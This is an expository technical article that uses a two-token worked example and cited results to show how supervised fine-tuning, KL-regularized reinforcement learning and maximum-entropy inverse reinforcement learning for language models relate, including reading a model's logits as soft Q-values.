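# Equivalences between supervised fine-tuning, KL-regularized reinforcement learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in language models

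## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it answers prompts the way they want.

Fine-tuning takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers from people or a stronger model, and train the model to give them higher probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward under which they would count as good answers, then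 trains the model to optimize that reward.

Supervised fine-tuning copies examples, KL-regularized reinforcement learning optimizes a reward, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers one. Under stated conditions, some of these methods are provably the same procedure, and a reward or value function can be computed from a fine-tuned model's probabilities. These results depend heavily on the conditions and on what "the same" means. Stating either precisely requires a common description of all three methods, and the usual one treats text generation as a sequence of decisions.

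### The token-level decision process

RL theory describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each step. Text generation fits this description fairly well. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state s as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a as the next token. The transition appends the token to the text. If it is the end-of-sequence token, the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it receives no further reward. A policy is a rule that gives every action a probability in every state. A language model's next-token distribution is such a rule, so "policy" and "model" mean the same thing here, and π stands for both.

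Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the starting state is "The color of the sky". The action "is" changes the state to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence.

Compared with robotics, say, this is an odd decision process. The transition rule is known in advance and involves no chance; only the choice of token is random. And since appending never erases anything, exactly one sequence of choices leads from a prompt to any given state. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore the product of its token probabilities, or in logarithms:

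log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

Many RL problems also have a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets γ to 1 for text because answers are finite. Sun and van der Schaar point out that at γ = 1 a correct answer of 300,000 tokens has the same value as a correct answer of 300, while a smaller γ favors brevity. Han and Hu treat finiteness as an assumption, namely that generation stops with probability one under every policy, and note that a maximum answer length enforces this in practice.

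In a conversation with a user or a software tool, the outside reply is also appended to the state, and *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that the transition is then no longer deterministic. Some of the equivalences depend on determinism, so this restricts their use with models that act as agents.

### The whole answer as one action

A coarser description of the same task has only one decision. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the episode ends after that action. RL theorists call this a contextual bandit, after a slot machine with one arm per possible action and payoffs that depend on the context. The number of possible actions is large. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at the low end of the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives, allows about a billion two-token answers.

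A model scores the same under the token-level and bandit descriptions. Han and Hu place the whole reward on the final token and zero on every earlier one, so the token rewards add up to the reward of the answer. The token-level description can also assign a value to a half-written answer and give a reward before the answer is finished. The bandit description can do neither, because it treats the whole answer as a single action.

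Developers commonly fit the reward to human judgments of complete answers, as in a bandit, and then run an RL algorithm that estimates values token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this mix of the two approaches an interesting contradiction.

### The two-token example

A small language model with one prompt and two tokens, A and B, illustrates the definitions. Every answer is exactly two tokens long, so there are four possible answers and no decision about when to stop. Fine-tuning starts from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which here gives each token probability 0.5 at each step. The training set contains ten demonstrations.

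| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Demonstrations (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 6 |
| AB | 0.25 | 2 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 |

Three probabilities completely describe any model of this kind: that of A as the first token, of A after A, and of A after B. The small model can represent every distribution over its four answers, so it works in what theorists call function space, the idealized setting where a model can take any form. A real network cannot represent every possible distribution over text, even with billions of parameters.

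### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y)

With natural logarithms, the uniform reference model has entropy log 4 ≈ 1.386, the maximum for four answers. The demonstration frequencies have entropy 1.089. A model that always writes AA has entropy zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

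KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its average is taken over p, so the order of the distributions matters. The divergence is 0.297 from the demonstration frequencies to the reference model and 0.295 in the other order. The difference is small here, but it can be infinite. For a model that always writes AA, KL(AA-only, uniform) is 1.386, while KL(uniform, AA-only) is infinite because the uniform model produces answers to which the AA-only model gives probability zero.

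The KL divergence between two models' whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* to show that the bandit view and the token view, including the penalty, are interchangeable when γ = 1. The identity holds in the small example. Among the demonstrations, the first token is A eight times in ten, which contributes 0.193. After an A, the second token is A six times in eight, which gives a divergence of 0.131, weighted by the 0.8 probability that the first token is A. After a B, the split is even and contributes nothing. The sum is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.131 ≈ 0.297, as before.

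The temperature β sets how much entropy or KL divergence counts against reward. Suppose a policy maximizes reward plus β times entropy. Define the soft Q-function Q(s, a) as the best attainable total of reward and weighted entropy after taking action a in state s, and the soft value V(s) as the best attainable total from s before any choice. The optimal policy is then a Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β):

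π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ), where V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / β )

If Q is 1 for token A and 0 for token B, A has a probability of 0.731 at β = 1. Halving β raises that to 0.881, and doubling it lowers it to 0.622. At β = 1 the soft value is 1.313, which is more than the larger Q-value because it includes an entropy bonus for not always choosing A.

Penalizing KL divergence from a reference model is nearly the same as adding an entropy bonus. Rafailov and colleagues write the penalty as an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref for each token. When the reference model is uniform, as in the two-token example, that extra reward is the same for every answer, so the KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant.

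### Three objectives

Text generation has no built-in reward. Sun and van der Schaar contrast it with a board game, where the rules determine who wins; for text, someone has to construct the reward from data. The three training methods deal with the missing reward differently.

SFT does without a reward. It is maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum over tokens:

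maximize over π: Σ_demonstrations Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

In RL terms this is behavioral cloning, supervised learning of the expert's action in each state that the expert visited. For the two-token example the sum is

6 log π(AA) + 2 log π(AB) + log π(BA) + log π(BB)

The average loss per demonstration is the negative of the total log-likelihood divided by ten. It equals the entropy of the demonstration frequencies plus KL(frequencies, π). The entropy is 1.089 and does not depend on the model. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the frequencies, so SFT gives AA, AB, BA and BB the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Counting token by token gives the same probabilities. For example, the first token is A with probability 0.8 and a second A follows it with probability 0.75, so AA has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The loss falls from 1.386 at the reference model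 to its minimum of 1.089.

KL-regularized RL assumes that someone has supplied a reward r:

maximize over π: E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

E_π means the average over answers that the model itself generates, and the KL term uses the same average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the penalty limits drift away from normal language, forgetting of earlier abilities, and over-optimization of a reward that is only a proxy for what people want. The demonstrations do not appear in this formula, but they can enter through the reference model, which is often trained by SFT, or through the reward.

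Maximum-entropy inverse RL infers a reward from demonstrations. Without further assumptions, this problem has no unique answer, because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behavior, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the demonstrations come from a policy that maximizes reward plus weighted entropy, as *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) words it. Such an expert chooses answers somewhat randomly, with better answers exponentially more likely. Under this assumption, a zero reward predicts uniformly random answers, which the ten demonstrations contradict.

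Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as a minimum over rewards and a maximum over policies:

minimize over r, maximize over π: E_π[ r ] + β H(π) − E_demonstrations[ r ]

The inner step takes a candidate reward and finds the policy that does best under it, entropy bonus included. The outer step looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of that best policy. (Their own entropy is a fixed number, so leaving it out of the formula changes nothing.)

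In the two-token example with β = 1, if every reward is zero, the best policy is uniform and scores 1.386. The demonstrations' average reward is 0, so the objective is also 1.386. A reward of 1 for AA alone raises the best score to 1.744 and the demonstrations' average reward to 0.6, so the objective falls to 1.144. A reward of 3 for AA is too large, because the best policy would then write AA 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in the data, and the objective rises to 1.339.

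### Three senses of "equivalent"

Papers in this area use the word "equivalent" for claims of very different strength.

A claim of equivalence may mean that two training problems have the *same optimum*, so that the best model for one is also the best model for the other. Often the optimum is taken over function space, that is, over all possible functions rather than those a particular network can represent. Such a claim does not describe how the model changes during training. It may also fail if the network cannot represent the shared optimum, or if training stops before reaching it, as all real training does.

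A much stronger claim is that two methods have the *same loss for every parameter value*, up to an added constant or a positive factor. Their gradients, the directions of steepest change that training follows, then also agree everywhere up to that factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a slightly looser formal definition. Two minimization problems are equivalent if there is a one-to-one pairing between their candidates and a strictly increasing function that maps the loss of each candidate to the loss of the one paired with it. In their theorem connecting inverse RL to maximum likelihood, that function is division by β.

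A claim of equivalence may also mean only that two methods have the *same gradient at one point*, typically the current model. Their next small step is then the same, but later steps can differ. An even weaker claim is that the gradients share a template. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradients of SFT and RL in one form with four components. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but two gradients in that form are equal only if their components are equal.

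The distinction matters for a popular way of coding the KL penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that for a single decision the coded penalty's gradient is that of KL(π_ref, π), not the intended KL(π, π_ref). Both divergences are minimized at π = π_ref, where both gradients are zero, but the two penalties lead to different models once a reward is added. If each answer in the two-token example is treated as one action, with a reward of 1 for AA and 0 for the others, then at β = 1 the intended penalty gives AA a probability of 0.475 and the coded one gives it 0.5. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.93.

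When a loss is an average over the model's own samples, software can compute its value correctly but its gradient incorrectly. The average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over such samples equals the KL divergence at every parameter value. But if software differentiates this quantity on samples already drawn, the gradient leaves out how changing the model would change the samples, and it averages to zero. Shah and colleagues trained two models on math problems with the penalty coded this way, at four values of β. Training became unstable at two of the four values for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Putting the same quantity into the reward instead gives the correct gradient on average, and training stayed stable in their runs.

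## When inferring a reward is the same as maximum likelihood

In the two-token example, SFT reaches a loss of 1.089. If the reward can be any function of the answer, inverse RL produces the same model and therefore the same loss. The proof is short and relies on the fact that appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome.

### Matching features with maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict which routes taxi drivers take. They described each route by features such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assumed that the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights θ. An earlier approach looked for a policy with the same average feature values as the drivers. If the reward has this form, any such policy earns the same average reward as the drivers, whatever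 the true weights are. But many policies match these averages, and the earlier approach had no rule for choosing among them.

Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over routes that has the most entropy among those with the right averages. It has an exponential form:

P(path) = exp( θ · f(path) ) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) is the list of feature counts, θ · f(path) is the path's reward, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e times as likely.

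The same weights also maximize the likelihood of the observed routes. The gradient of the routes' average log-probability is the drivers' average feature counts minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two averages match. On a fixed road network, maximum-entropy inverse RL was therefore a maximum-likelihood method from the start.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and covered about 13,000 trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always predicts the fastest route. A third model, which scored 77.3 percent, set the probability of each turn by the value of the single best way to continue. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, this third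 model gives those two a probability of one quarter each and the other route one half. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third, because its soft value includes all the ways to continue.

### Why random outcomes required a causal form

On a road network, a given turn always leads to the same street. For settings where actions have random outcomes, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies a path's exponential weight by the probabilities of the outcomes along it. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) explained why this approximation goes wrong.

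Suppose a language-model agent has a search tool that returns a useful page or a useless one, each with probability 0.5. With β = 1, let the soft value be 2 once the useful page is in the context and 0 once the useless one is. A search is then worth 1 on average, but the approximation gives log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) ≈ 1.43, because averaging exponentials gives more weight to the higher value. If answering from memory is worth 1.2, a Boltzmann policy with the correct average searches 45 percent of the time, while the approximation predicts 56 percent. Ziebart and colleagues describe the implied agent as incurring a penalty to choose its next state, ignoring the actual probabilities.

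The older methods condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including those that come later, which an agent cannot know when it acts. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has already happened:

H_causal = Σ_t H( a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1} )

Maximizing it under the same feature constraints gives a Boltzmann policy whose soft Q-function contains a plain average over next states:

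Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated chases, in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes fail. The causal version consistently predicted the agents' actions better. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the causal version the most popular formulation of inverse RL. The two versions are the same for plain text, because the average over next states has only one term.

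### The return decomposition

The 2010 paper states that fitting the causal model yields the maximum-likelihood weights. In the preliminary notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) derived the SFT objective for language models from a KL divergence between answer distributions, without using a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do include the reward, in an identity that holds for each demonstration separately.

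It starts from the Boltzmann policy that is optimal for some candidate reward r. Taking the logarithm of an action's probability and multiplying by −β gives

−β log π(a_t | s_t) = V(s_t) − r(s_t, a_t) − E[ V(s_{t+1}) ]

The next step is to add this up over a whole demonstration. The values would cancel in pairs if the last term were the value of the state that actually came next. To make them cancel, replace the expectation with the actual value and keep the difference as a residual:

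δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[ V(s_{t+1}) ]

Every value except the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

−β Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) = V(s_1) − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + Σ_t δ_t

The left side is β times the demonstration's SFT loss. On the right, V(s_1) − Σ r is the demonstration's inverse-RL loss, which is the best attainable score minus the demonstration's own reward. The residuals measure how much better or worse the random outcomes were than their average.

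If the next state is certain, its value equals its expectation, so δ is zero. The two losses and their gradients are then equal up to the factor β for every demonstration and every candidate reward.

If transitions are random, δ still averages to zero over unlimited demonstrations, whatever policy the demonstrator follows, because outcomes average to their expectation. The equivalence therefore holds for the expected losses, but it generally fails on a finite dataset, where the average outcome rarely equals its expectation exactly.

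Even plain text has one random step, the draw of the prompt. The inverse-RL loss averages the soft value over all possible prompts, but a training set contains a particular sample of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the losses match again if the average is taken over the training prompts instead.

### Free and restricted rewards in the two-token example

With β = 1 and no restriction on the reward, inverse RL can set the reward of each answer to the logarithm of its frequency: −0.511 for AA, −1.609 for AB, and −2.303 for each of BA and BB. The exponentials of these rewards add up to one, so the soft value at the prompt is zero. The demonstrations' average reward is −1.089, so the loss is 1.089. The optimal policy for this reward is the SFT model.

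If the reward is restricted to θ times the number of A's in the answer, A has probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ) at both positions, regardless of the other token. The demonstrations contain 15 A's among 20 tokens, so matching the feature requires a probability of 0.75. This gives θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and a different model from SFT's. A reward for AA alone also has one free parameter, whose fitted value is ln 4.5 ≈ 1.504, and produces a third model.

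| | Free reward (same as SFT) | θ × number of A's | Reward for AA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.6 | 0.5625 | 0.6 |
| AB | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 0.133 |
| BA | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.133 |
| BB | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.133 |
| Loss | 1.089 | 1.125 | 1.112 |

The return decomposition holds in every column. For AB under the second reward, the soft value at the prompt is log 16 ≈ 2.773 and the reward is 1.099. Their difference is 1.674, which equals −log 0.1875.

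The theorem still holds, although two of the three models differ from the SFT solution. Inverse RL is equivalent to maximum likelihood *over the policies that the reward class induces*. Rewards that count A's induce only policies that write A with the same probability at each position. Among those policies, a probability of 0.75 maximizes likelihood and gives a loss of 1.125, the lowest that either method can reach. SFT is equivalent to inverse RL without this restriction only if the reward class can induce every policy that SFT could choose.

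### A search with a random result

Suppose the search agent's dataset has ten demonstrations, of which seven got the useful page, with value 2, and three got the useless one, with value 0. The expected value was 1, so the residual δ is +1 seven times and −1 three times. Its average is 0.4, so β times the SFT loss exceeds the inverse-RL loss by 0.4 per demonstration.

The gap between the two losses varies with the reward, because it depends on the values of the two pages, and those depend on the reward. If the gap were 0.4 for every reward, the same reward would minimize both losses. Suppose the agent always searches. With the useful page, it can quote the page for a reward of θ or leave it unquoted for a reward of 0. With the useless page, its only option has a reward of 0. The useless page then has value 0 and the useful page has value log(1 + e^θ), which is 2 when θ is about 1.855. Suppose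 also that the demonstrator quoted the page in four of the seven cases where it was useful.

Maximum likelihood uses only those seven cases, in which the agent quotes the useful page 57 percent of the time, so it estimates θ = 0.288. Inverse RL matches the average number of quotes per demonstration, 0.4, and assumes, correctly, that a search finds a useful page only half the time. To reach that average, the model has to quote 80 percent of useful pages, which gives θ = 1.386. The searches in the demonstrations happened to find useful pages more than half the time, and inverse RL wrongly attributes the resulting extra quotes to a higher reward for quoting. With six quotes instead of four, no finite θ would fit, because the model would have to quote useful pages more often than it finds them.

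The 2010 paper avoids this by requiring that the demonstrations' feature averages also be computed with the known transition probabilities. When half of all searches find a useful page, quoting 57 percent of those pages gives an average of 0.286 quotes per search. Inverse RL also returns 57 percent if it matches this average instead of 0.4. A footnote in the 2008 paper suggests a similar correction. Both fixes require the probabilities of the random outcomes, which a developer might know for a simulated helicopter but probably not for a web search.

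### Rewards that are log-probabilities

The second part of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem starts with a set of policies p and turns each into a reward:

r(s, a) = β log p(a | s)

At the last step, the soft value under this reward is β log Σ_a p(a | s), which is β log 1 = 0. One step earlier, the soft Q-function is β log p plus an expected future value of zero, so the soft value is zero again. The same argument applies at every earlier step, back to the prompt. Because every state has the same value, it doesn't matter to the value which state a transition leads to, so δ is zero even when transitions are random.

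This makes SFT over any set of policies equivalent to inverse RL over the matching log-probability rewards, on finite data and with random tool results. In the two-token example, the first A has reward log 0.8 = −0.223 and the second A has reward log 0.75 = −0.288. These rewards add up to −0.511, the free reward of AA.

One condition is that the log-probabilities are bounded, since an answer with probability zero would need a reward of minus infinity. The usual output layer of a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but training can push the probability toward zero. If BB were missing from the demonstrations, the two-token example would have no best finite reward, because lowering the reward for BB would always reduce the loss further.

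The drawback of this generality is that a reward of this form contains no information that the policy lacks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such a reward myopic. For the search agent, it records how often the demonstrator searched, but the useful page and the useless page both have value zero, so it doesn't indicate that the purpose of searching is to find the useful page.

### Convexity

The inverse-RL loss is convex in the reward because it is a maximum, over policies, of expressions that are linear in the reward. Convexity means that the loss halfway between any two reward functions is never above the average of their losses, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

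When transitions are certain, the likelihood loss equals the inverse reinforcement learning loss up to a constant factor, so it is also convex. Random transitions add residuals, each of which is the difference between two convex functions of the reward, so the likelihood loss need not be convex. The 2008 paper mentioned that the likelihood can be non-convex with random transitions but did not work this out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two steps, two rewards to fit and a single demonstration. The likelihood loss is 1.292 for one pair of rewards and 1.480 for another, but 1.643 for the pair halfway between them. A method that only takes steps that lower the loss therefore cannot follow a straight line from one pair to the other.

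This convexity is of limited help for language models, even without tools. The loss is convex in the reward, or in weights θ that multiply fixed features, but a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so training one is a non-convex problem with either method. The set of log-probability rewards is not convex either. The average of the logarithms of two different policies has exponentials that add up to less than one, so it is not the logarithm of any policy.

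### How the error shrinks with more demonstrations

For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the learned model, in excess of that for the best model the reward class can induce, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The demonstrator need not fit the class. The squared error of the reward weights shrinks at the same rate. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times as many required by earlier guarantees for inverse RL, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n. The result assumes that different weights lead to different behavior, but the demonstrations do not have to cover every state.

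When transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the class, the expected excess is about d/(2n) for large n. A lower bound shows that no other estimator can improve the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

Random transitions make inverse RL less efficient by adding noise to the feature averages. If the demonstrator in the search example really quotes 80 percent of useful pages, the error formula has 3 in place of d = 1, so inverse RL needs about three times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. Maximum likelihood avoids the noise but loses the guarantee of convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any inverse-RL method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when transitions are random. They report no experiments, so it is also unknown how much the faster rate matters in practice.

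### When a reward class is worth having

If inverse RL with a free reward returns the SFT model, there is little reason to infer the reward first. Restricting the reward can help when demonstrations are scarce. Suppose the frequencies in the two-token example are the demonstrator's true probabilities, and a developer draws a new sample of n demonstrations. A model with a free reward has three probabilities to estimate, so its expected KL divergence from the truth is about 1.5/n. If the reward is instead proportional to the number of A's, there is only one number to estimate. This restricted model's KL divergence would be 0.036 even with unlimited data, and estimation error adds about 0.6/n. The restricted model is therefore more accurate on average up to about 25 demonstrations, and the free-reward model is more accurate after that.

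These formulas are for large n, and in small samples they make the free reward look better than it is. A sample of ten would contain no BA or no BB 59 percent of the time, and a free reward would then give the missing answer zero probability.

The saving comes from having few numbers to fit, so a policy with few parameters offers it too. A reward that counts A's, for example, adds nothing, because a developer could get the same model by fitting a single probability of writing A by maximum likelihood. A reward has the advantage when it is simple but the policy it induces is hard to write down. The reward for AA alone contains one number, yet the first token is A with probability 0.733, and the second is A with probability 0.818 after an A and 0.5 after a B. In a long text, a reward for code that passes its tests, for example, would affect almost every token in a way that nobody could specify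 by hand. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same distinction. They prefer inverse RL if a low-dimensional reward explains the demonstrator and the policy is difficult to parametrize, and behavioral cloning if a low-dimensional policy fits but no reward in the class induces it. Their comparison leaves out the computation required, which is considerable for a language model because evaluating a candidate reward means finding its optimal policy by RL.

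A restricted reward can also be good enough for some purposes. The model that counts A's writes AA too rarely, but its answers contain 1.5 A's on average, as the demonstrations do. If only the number of A's matters, the model performs as well as the demonstrator even though it gets every individual probability wrong.

The other reason to want a reward is that the environment may change. Suppose the search agent's tool improves, so that it finds a useful page 90 percent of the time instead of 50. Answering from memory is still worth 1.2, but a search is now worth 1.8. An agent that optimizes the original reward again will search 65 percent of the time, up from 45. A cloned policy stays at 45 percent. So does an agent that optimizes the log-probability reward again, because both pages have value zero under that reward, so the better odds make no difference.

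The taxi model relied on this kind of transfer. Each destination defines a slightly different decision process, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted one set of weights to trips with many destinations. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) likewise notes that rewards built from features can carry over to new scenarios with the same features. The transfer depends on the features because many rewards fit the behavior in the original environment but would lead to different behavior in a new one. For a model that only writes text, appending a token has the same effect in every task and mainly the prompt changes, so the reward has to depend on properties that answers to different prompts share. A separate number for each answer, like the free reward in the two-token example, cannot be used to score answers to a prompt that was absent from the demonstrations.

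## Reading a language model's logits as soft Q-values

A language model computes its probabilities from another set of numbers. For every token in the vocabulary, the network outputs a real number called a logit, q(s, a), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp( q(s, a) ) / Σ_b exp( q(s, b) )

A Boltzmann policy at β = 1 is also a softmax, with the soft Q-function in place of the logits. (Dividing every reward by β reduces any other temperature to this case.) The logits are soft Q-values only if there is a reward for which they equal the best attainable total of reward and entropy. For a model that only writes text, such a reward always exists, and computing it takes one subtraction per token.

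### The soft Bellman equation for text

Let s′ be the text s with token a appended. Since s′ is the only possible next state, the causal-entropy formula for the soft Q-function needs no average:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ_b exp( q(s′, b) )

If a ends the answer, nothing follows and q(s, a) = r(s, a). This is the soft Bellman equation for text.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation from the chain rule of probability, without using RL. Suppose that each complete answer has a weight equal to the exponential of its total reward, and a probability proportional to that weight. The probability of a first token is then the total weight of the answers that begin with it, divided by the total weight of all answers. The probability of each later token is the same kind of ratio, computed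 only over answers that begin with the tokens already chosen. The soft value V(s) is the logarithm of a similar sum over all completions of s, where each completion is weighted by the exponential of the reward still to come.

In the two-token example, let the rewards be ln 6 for AA, ln 2 for AB, and 0 for BA and BB, all paid on the second token. These are the free rewards from inverse RL with ln 10 added to each, which makes the arithmetic easier and changes no probability. The calculation runs backward from the end of the answer:

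| Text so far | Logit of A | Logit of B | Soft value | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt + A | ln 6 | ln 2 | ln 8 | 0.75 |
| Prompt + B | 0 | 0 | ln 2 | 0.5 |
| Prompt | ln 8 | ln 2 | ln 10 | 0.8 |

Neither first token earns any reward itself, so a model that used the rewards alone as logits would start with A half the time and write AA with probability 0.375. Adding the soft value of the next state to each reward raises the probability of a first A to 0.8 and that of AA to 0.6, matching the SFT model.

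Running the equation the other way recovers the reward from the logits:

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′)

For the first A, this formula gives a reward of ln 8 − ln 8 = 0, and for the second A it gives ln 6. These rewards depend on the exact logits, which the probabilities do not determine. Adding 1 to both logits after the first A leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the first A's reward to −1 and adds 1 to the reward of whichever token follows. The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between these logits or between the many rewards that fit the same policy.

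### Soft Q-learning before and after it reached text

Blondel and colleagues credit the underlying equivalence to 2017 work on general RL, including *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* by Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, and papers by groups led by Nachum and Haarnoja. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly to raise reward plus entropy, while soft Q-learning adjusts a Q-function until it satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The Boltzmann formula converts the solution of one problem into that of the other.

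Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, applied this to text generation by treating the logits of an ordinary language model as its Q-function, without changing the network. They wanted a Q-function because policy-gradient training uses the model's own samples, and an untrained model mostly produces gibberish with zero reward. Q-learning can also use text from other sources, but the usual version has two weaknesses here. It updates the Q-value of only one token at a time, out of a vocabulary of thousands, and it fits each value to an estimate from the Q-function itself. When the only reward arrives at the end of the text, the early estimates barely reflect that reward.

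Guo and colleagues got around both problems with path consistency, a method from Nachum's group. It relies on the return decomposition, which for text at β = 1 is

V(prompt) = r(answer) − log π(answer)

At the optimum this equation holds for every answer. In the two-token example, AA gives ln 6 − ln 0.6 = ln 10, and BB gives 0 − ln 0.1 = ln 10. Training penalizes the squared difference between the two sides and can use any text. The final reward directly affects the update for every token. Because log π depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, each update changes all of them.

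If all the logits start at zero, the right side exceeds the left by 2.48 for AA and by 0.69 for BB, so the first update pushes up the log-probability of AA about 3.6 times as strongly as that of BB. SFT pushes equally on every demonstration. Guo and colleagues applied their method where good demonstrations are scarce: learning from noisy or negative examples, writing text that fools a classifier, and writing prompts that steer another language model. They report that it outperformed earlier RL methods and algorithms designed for each task. They describe it as competitive with maximum likelihood on ordinary supervised tasks.

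### Which token rewards a language model can represent

Guo and colleagues used the Q-function reading to train a model on a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues asked what reward an existing model implies, and proved that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level decision process. One half of the proof is the subtraction above, which yields a reward for any Q-function. The other half shows that different rewards give different Q-functions. If two rewards differ, we can work backward from the ends of the answers to the first token where they disagree. The rewards agree on everything after that token, so the next state has the same soft value under both, and the two Q-functions must differ at that token. This argument requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds for text because each token makes it longer.

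Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they note that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights, whose gibberish is optimal under its implied reward. The result therefore doesn't show whether a particular model has learned anything. It becomes useful when training has tied the implied reward to something people want.

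Their second theorem makes that connection through preferences. It assumes that people compare two complete answers to the same prompt and prefer one with a probability that is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. Under this assumption, for *any* reward on individual tokens, there is a policy π whose log-ratio rewards β log(π/π_ref) predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such comparisons without a separate reward model, therefore loses no generality by scoring answers with log-ratios.

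The theorem does not promise to recover the original token rewards. With a reference model, V(s) becomes the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(q), and the optimal policy's log-ratio for a token is

β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

RL theorists call the right side the advantage of the token. It measures how much the token improves on the value of the text before it. Two token rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping give the same advantages, and comparing complete answers cannot distinguish the two rewards.

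### Credit for individual tokens

The advantage can spread a reward for a whole answer over its tokens. With the uniform reference model of the two-token example and β = 1, the soft value is ln 2.5 at the prompt, ln 4 after an A and 0 after a B. In the answer AA, the first token has a log-ratio of 0.470 and the second 0.405, although the reward arrives only at the end. In BA, the first token has a log-ratio of −0.916 and the second 0. It is reasonable that only the opening B has a negative log-ratio, because the two answers that start with B are equally good.

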